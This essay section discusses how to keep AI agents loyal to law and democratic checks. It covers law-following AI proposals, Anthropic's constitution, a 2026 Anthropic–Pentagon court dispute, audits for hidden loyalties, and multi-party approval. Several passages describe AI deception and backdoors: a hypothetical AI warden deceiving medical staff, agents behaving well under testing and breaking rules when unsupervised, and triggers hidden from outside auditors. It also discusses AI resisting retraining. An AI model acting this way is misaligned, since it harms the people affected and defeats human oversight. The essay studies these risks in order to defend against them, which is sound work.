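One possible remedy is to give AI systems a loyalty that ranks above their loyalty to the ruler. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to serve their principals only within the law. It contrasts such agents with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that helps its principal but avoids crimes that would get its principal into trouble. The henchman resembles Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because of the penalties. A ruler who controls the prosecutors faces few penalties, so his henchmen would have little reason to obey the law.

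Human officials have reasons to obey the law, including the fear of prosecution. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a prisoner who was rude to a guard, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. Under US law, the prisoner can sue the warden for damages. If an AI warden deceives the prison's medical staff in the same way, he can't sue it, because it is not a "person" under the relevant statute. The staff acted in good faith, and in some states the government itself is immune, so the prisoner may get no compensation, and the threat of a lawsuit no longer deters the warden.

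The proposal would place legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights. Language models can read statutes and look up new ones, whereas earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. *Algorithmic A-Legality* compares applying law to AI with reading a criminal statute to a horse. Current models can explain a statute quite well, so the comparison seems wrong about understanding. It is stronger as a point about motivation, because a system can understand a law and still ignore it.

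O'Keefe and colleagues would require AI agents to pass a test of law-following before being deployed in high-risk government work, such as policing and running prisons. They compare this to the rules that generally keep convicted felons out of the FBI and the armed forces. Courts could also cancel directives from unlawful agents, and government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that couldn't prove it had passed. Lawsuits after the event would be a weak safeguard on their own, because officials have many legal immunities and lawbreaking by an AI agent may be hard to detect.

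Privacy could benefit too. If the state could trust privately owned AI agents to obey the law, it would have less reason to monitor them and, through them, their owners. This assumes that officials watch people only because they fear crime.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds legal precedents for an actor with duties but no full personhood, including one in Spanish law. She is more doubtful about the engineering, since an agent might follow the law during testing and break it when supervision weakens. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that current training methods give no strong guarantee that an agent will obey the law, even if its developer sincerely wants it to.

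### Whose reading of the law?

An AI agent has to interpret the law in order to follow it. If it relies on its own judgement, it may reach strange conclusions and act on them in thousands of cases. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, provided that it doesn't count on bribing the judge or getting a presidential pardon. But many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. This is a particular problem with secret surveillance, because people rarely sue when they don't know the government is watching them.

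In the United States, the president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through Justice Department lawyers. In 2001 one of these lawyers wrote a memo supporting the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme. An AI analyst that deferred to official interpretations would have considered the programme lawful. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify that it was lawful. He and other senior officials prepared to resign, and President George W. Bush changed part of the programme.

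An agent that followed the courts instead might give judges too much power. A single district judge could change the behaviour of every government agent in the country with one ruling, which would give people a strong reason to pressure that judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of judges randomly chosen from around the country should hear such cases first. A panel would be harder to capture, though it might be slow in an emergency.

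An agent should not necessarily obey every law, either. O'Keefe and colleagues prioritize constitutional rights, the central parts of criminal law and basic duties not to injure people. They accept that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop. Schneier and Penney object to perfect enforcement for the same reason.

### The rules developers write

Some developers already tell their models to refuse certain orders. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, repeats the many-hands argument and asks the company's model, Claude, to refuse such orders as a soldier or official might. It forbids Claude from ever helping any person or group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme control over society.

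Under Anthropic's constitution, the model should judge whether power is legitimate as well as legal. Legitimacy depends on whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts or elections can still check that power, and whether the attempt is open or secret. Anthropic wants the model to care about such checks even where the law doesn't require them.

A soldier who won't fire on a crowd can be dismissed, but nobody can turn him overnight into one who will. Whoever controls Claude's training, however, can eventually remove its refusal, because Anthropic wants Claude to be free to refuse but not to resist retraining or shutdown. There are good safety reasons for this limit, since an AI system that resisted correction whenever it was confident in its judgment would be dangerous if its values were bad.

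The constitution also has exceptions. It covers Claude models for general use, and Anthropic says some specialised models don't fully fit it. Separate contract terms have let government customers do things ordinary users can't.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec*, ruled out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life. Anyone can read these rules and complain when a model breaks them. But a company can rewrite its rules, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a government's version of a model follows them.

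### Anthropic and the Department of War

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested whether a company could keep such limits. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic already let the military use Claude for weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

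Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's account of what followed. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept them, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

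Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company. The introduction to her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says the government went well beyond cancelling a contract. The government told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Lin called the record justifying this "slim". Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

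On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled the other way by two votes to one. The law at issue covers technology that somebody could "manipulate" so that it fails to work as expected. Anthropic argued this meant sabotage. Judge Gregory Katsas replied that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is also manipulation, even with "noble intentions". In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought the law didn't cover a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions. The majority said its decision didn't conflict with Lin's, because the law in her case requires an "adversary", which implies bad intent.

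The evidence that Claude might fail in an operation was limited. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The department feared that a refusal during fighting could lead to deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery. The court was satisfied that Anthropic trained the model and could offer updates.

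On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, seventeen former national security officials supported the petition, complaining that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he formally made it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse still expected the full court to take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

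### A company or an elected government

The government has a reasonable democratic argument, since voters choose the president and Congress but not Amodei. If one company can forbid surveillance that the law allows, another could forbid the defence of an ally. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of essential military AI keeping control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what the system will do.

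Anthropic's case depends on how much the law allows. Amodei argued in February that the government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Few people would have foreseen this when Congress wrote the relevant laws. "All lawful uses" could therefore include much of what the public would call mass surveillance.

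Both arguments are fairly persuasive, and they concern somewhat different questions. An elected legislature should set the limits on surveillance, for the reasons the government gives. Until it does, a company that states openly what it won't sell leaves the government free to buy from someone else. Punishing the company beyond that is harder to defend, because other suppliers may then drop their own limits before anyone has debated them.

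The dispute also shows how AI changes the many-hands argument. A company that refuses can withdraw thousands of AI analysts at once, which no individual official could do. But officials who want to overcome that refusal need to pressure or replace only one company.

A law-following AI, which would accept "all lawful uses" and refuse only unlawful ones, might not satisfy both sides, because on the majority's reading, training a model to refuse anything could count as manipulation. The department asked only for lawful uses, so it would find it awkward to object when the AI refused unlawful orders, but it could still insist on deciding which orders were lawful.

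### Searching for hidden loyalties

An audit is the most direct check on a secret loyalty, but auditors need access to the system's internals. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

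An auditor who only asks a model questions is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If a model acts against its user in one request in a million, an auditor who tries 100,000 random requests has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it happen. If the trigger is a random code of eight letters, there are more than 200 billion possibilities, far too many to find by guessing. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of outside testing will reveal.

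Even a good audit covers only the version the auditors saw, so someone must check that the police are running the same file and repeat the audit after each update. A developer can obstruct this work by withholding the training data, and a government can do so by classifying the system. Auditors who can refuse permission to deploy are therefore more useful than auditors who can only write a report. They hardly need to search for a singular loyalty, because the orders the system accepts are written down, but somebody still has to be able to object.

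### Approval by several bodies

Requiring several bodies to approve each update would stop an insider from single-handedly building a loyalty into the AI. Requiring the same approval for dangerous orders, such as mass arrests, would weaken an AI's loyalty to any one party. The encrypted phone-mast search works in a similar way.

The best rule depends on what the bodies might do wrong. Suppose a ruler has an independent 10 per cent chance of capturing each of three bodies, and a captured body will approve abuses and block security fixes he dislikes.

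| Approval needed from | Chance that he can force an abuse through | Chance that he can block a fix |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 10% | 10% |
| All three bodies | 0.1% | 27% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Unanimity suits orders the state can do without, such as an order to arrest legislators. A two-thirds rule seems better for updates, because delaying them can also be dangerous. But the figures in the table assume that the three bodies are independent. If the president appoints all three heads, he may well capture the bodies together, and every figure could return to 10 per cent.

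Even with these approvals, three honest officials can sign off on an update with a hidden backdoor if none of them has the staff to inspect it. The technical controls must also enforce the approvals. If an engineer can bypass them in an emergency, a ruler has a reason to declare an emergency.

### AI systems with different allegiances

AI systems that answer to different institutions could also monitor one another. The legislature's system could examine orders given to the police system, and the courts' system could check warrants. As with Shulman's rival advisers, a slanted answer from one would stand out if the others disagreed. These systems could read far more orders than any human committee, which may become essential if the government's AI agents make decisions too quickly for people to follow.

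This works only if the systems are really different. If a legislature and a president buy copies of the same model, both copies will have any hidden loyalty the model has. Even separately trained systems could share faults, because developers often use similar data and methods. A ruler could also leave the legislature's system intact but cut off its access to police records, so that it had nothing to examine.

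Giving AI systems different allegiances is more dangerous when they control weapons. A president's drones and a legislature's drones might deter each other, but might also fight. It seems wiser to let rival systems inspect orders and raise alarms, while people from more than one institution keep the power to stop an operation.

### When the law is unjust

All these checks assume that the law is worth enforcing. On 23 March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The government had already arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and armed Nazis filled the building. A careful law-following AI might have questioned whether the vote was valid. If it had accepted the result, it would have enforced almost everything that came afterwards.

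Rulers can also rewrite the law without violence. Hungary's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, with about 53 per cent of the party-list vote, and used that majority to pass a new constitution. An AI system that refused only unlawful orders would have had few grounds to refuse the government's orders.

A system designed to keep following the old constitution would also block good reforms. If it had been bound to American law as of 1850, it would have had to return escaped slaves to their owners. That would be a form of lock-in, even if its designers meant well. A better compromise is to slow changes to the system's basic rules by requiring a supermajority and an intervening election. This gives the public time to object, but it can't prevent an injustice that the public supports.

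Under Anthropic's approach, an AI considers legitimacy as well as law, so it could in principle recognise the Enabling Act as a seizure of power. That would depend on a company's idea of legitimacy and a model's judgement of disputed facts. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law partly because elected legislatures made it. This argument is strong where elections are free, but much weaker after a ruler has abolished them.

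The two standards might work together if the model followed the law in ordinary cases and refused only a short list of extreme acts, such as cancelling elections or arresting legislators for their votes. People could debate the list in advance, but it would still miss many injustices that develop gradually, including discriminatory laws that most people support. That is a reason to keep people in posts such as those that control detention, because they can refuse an unjust order even when it is legal.
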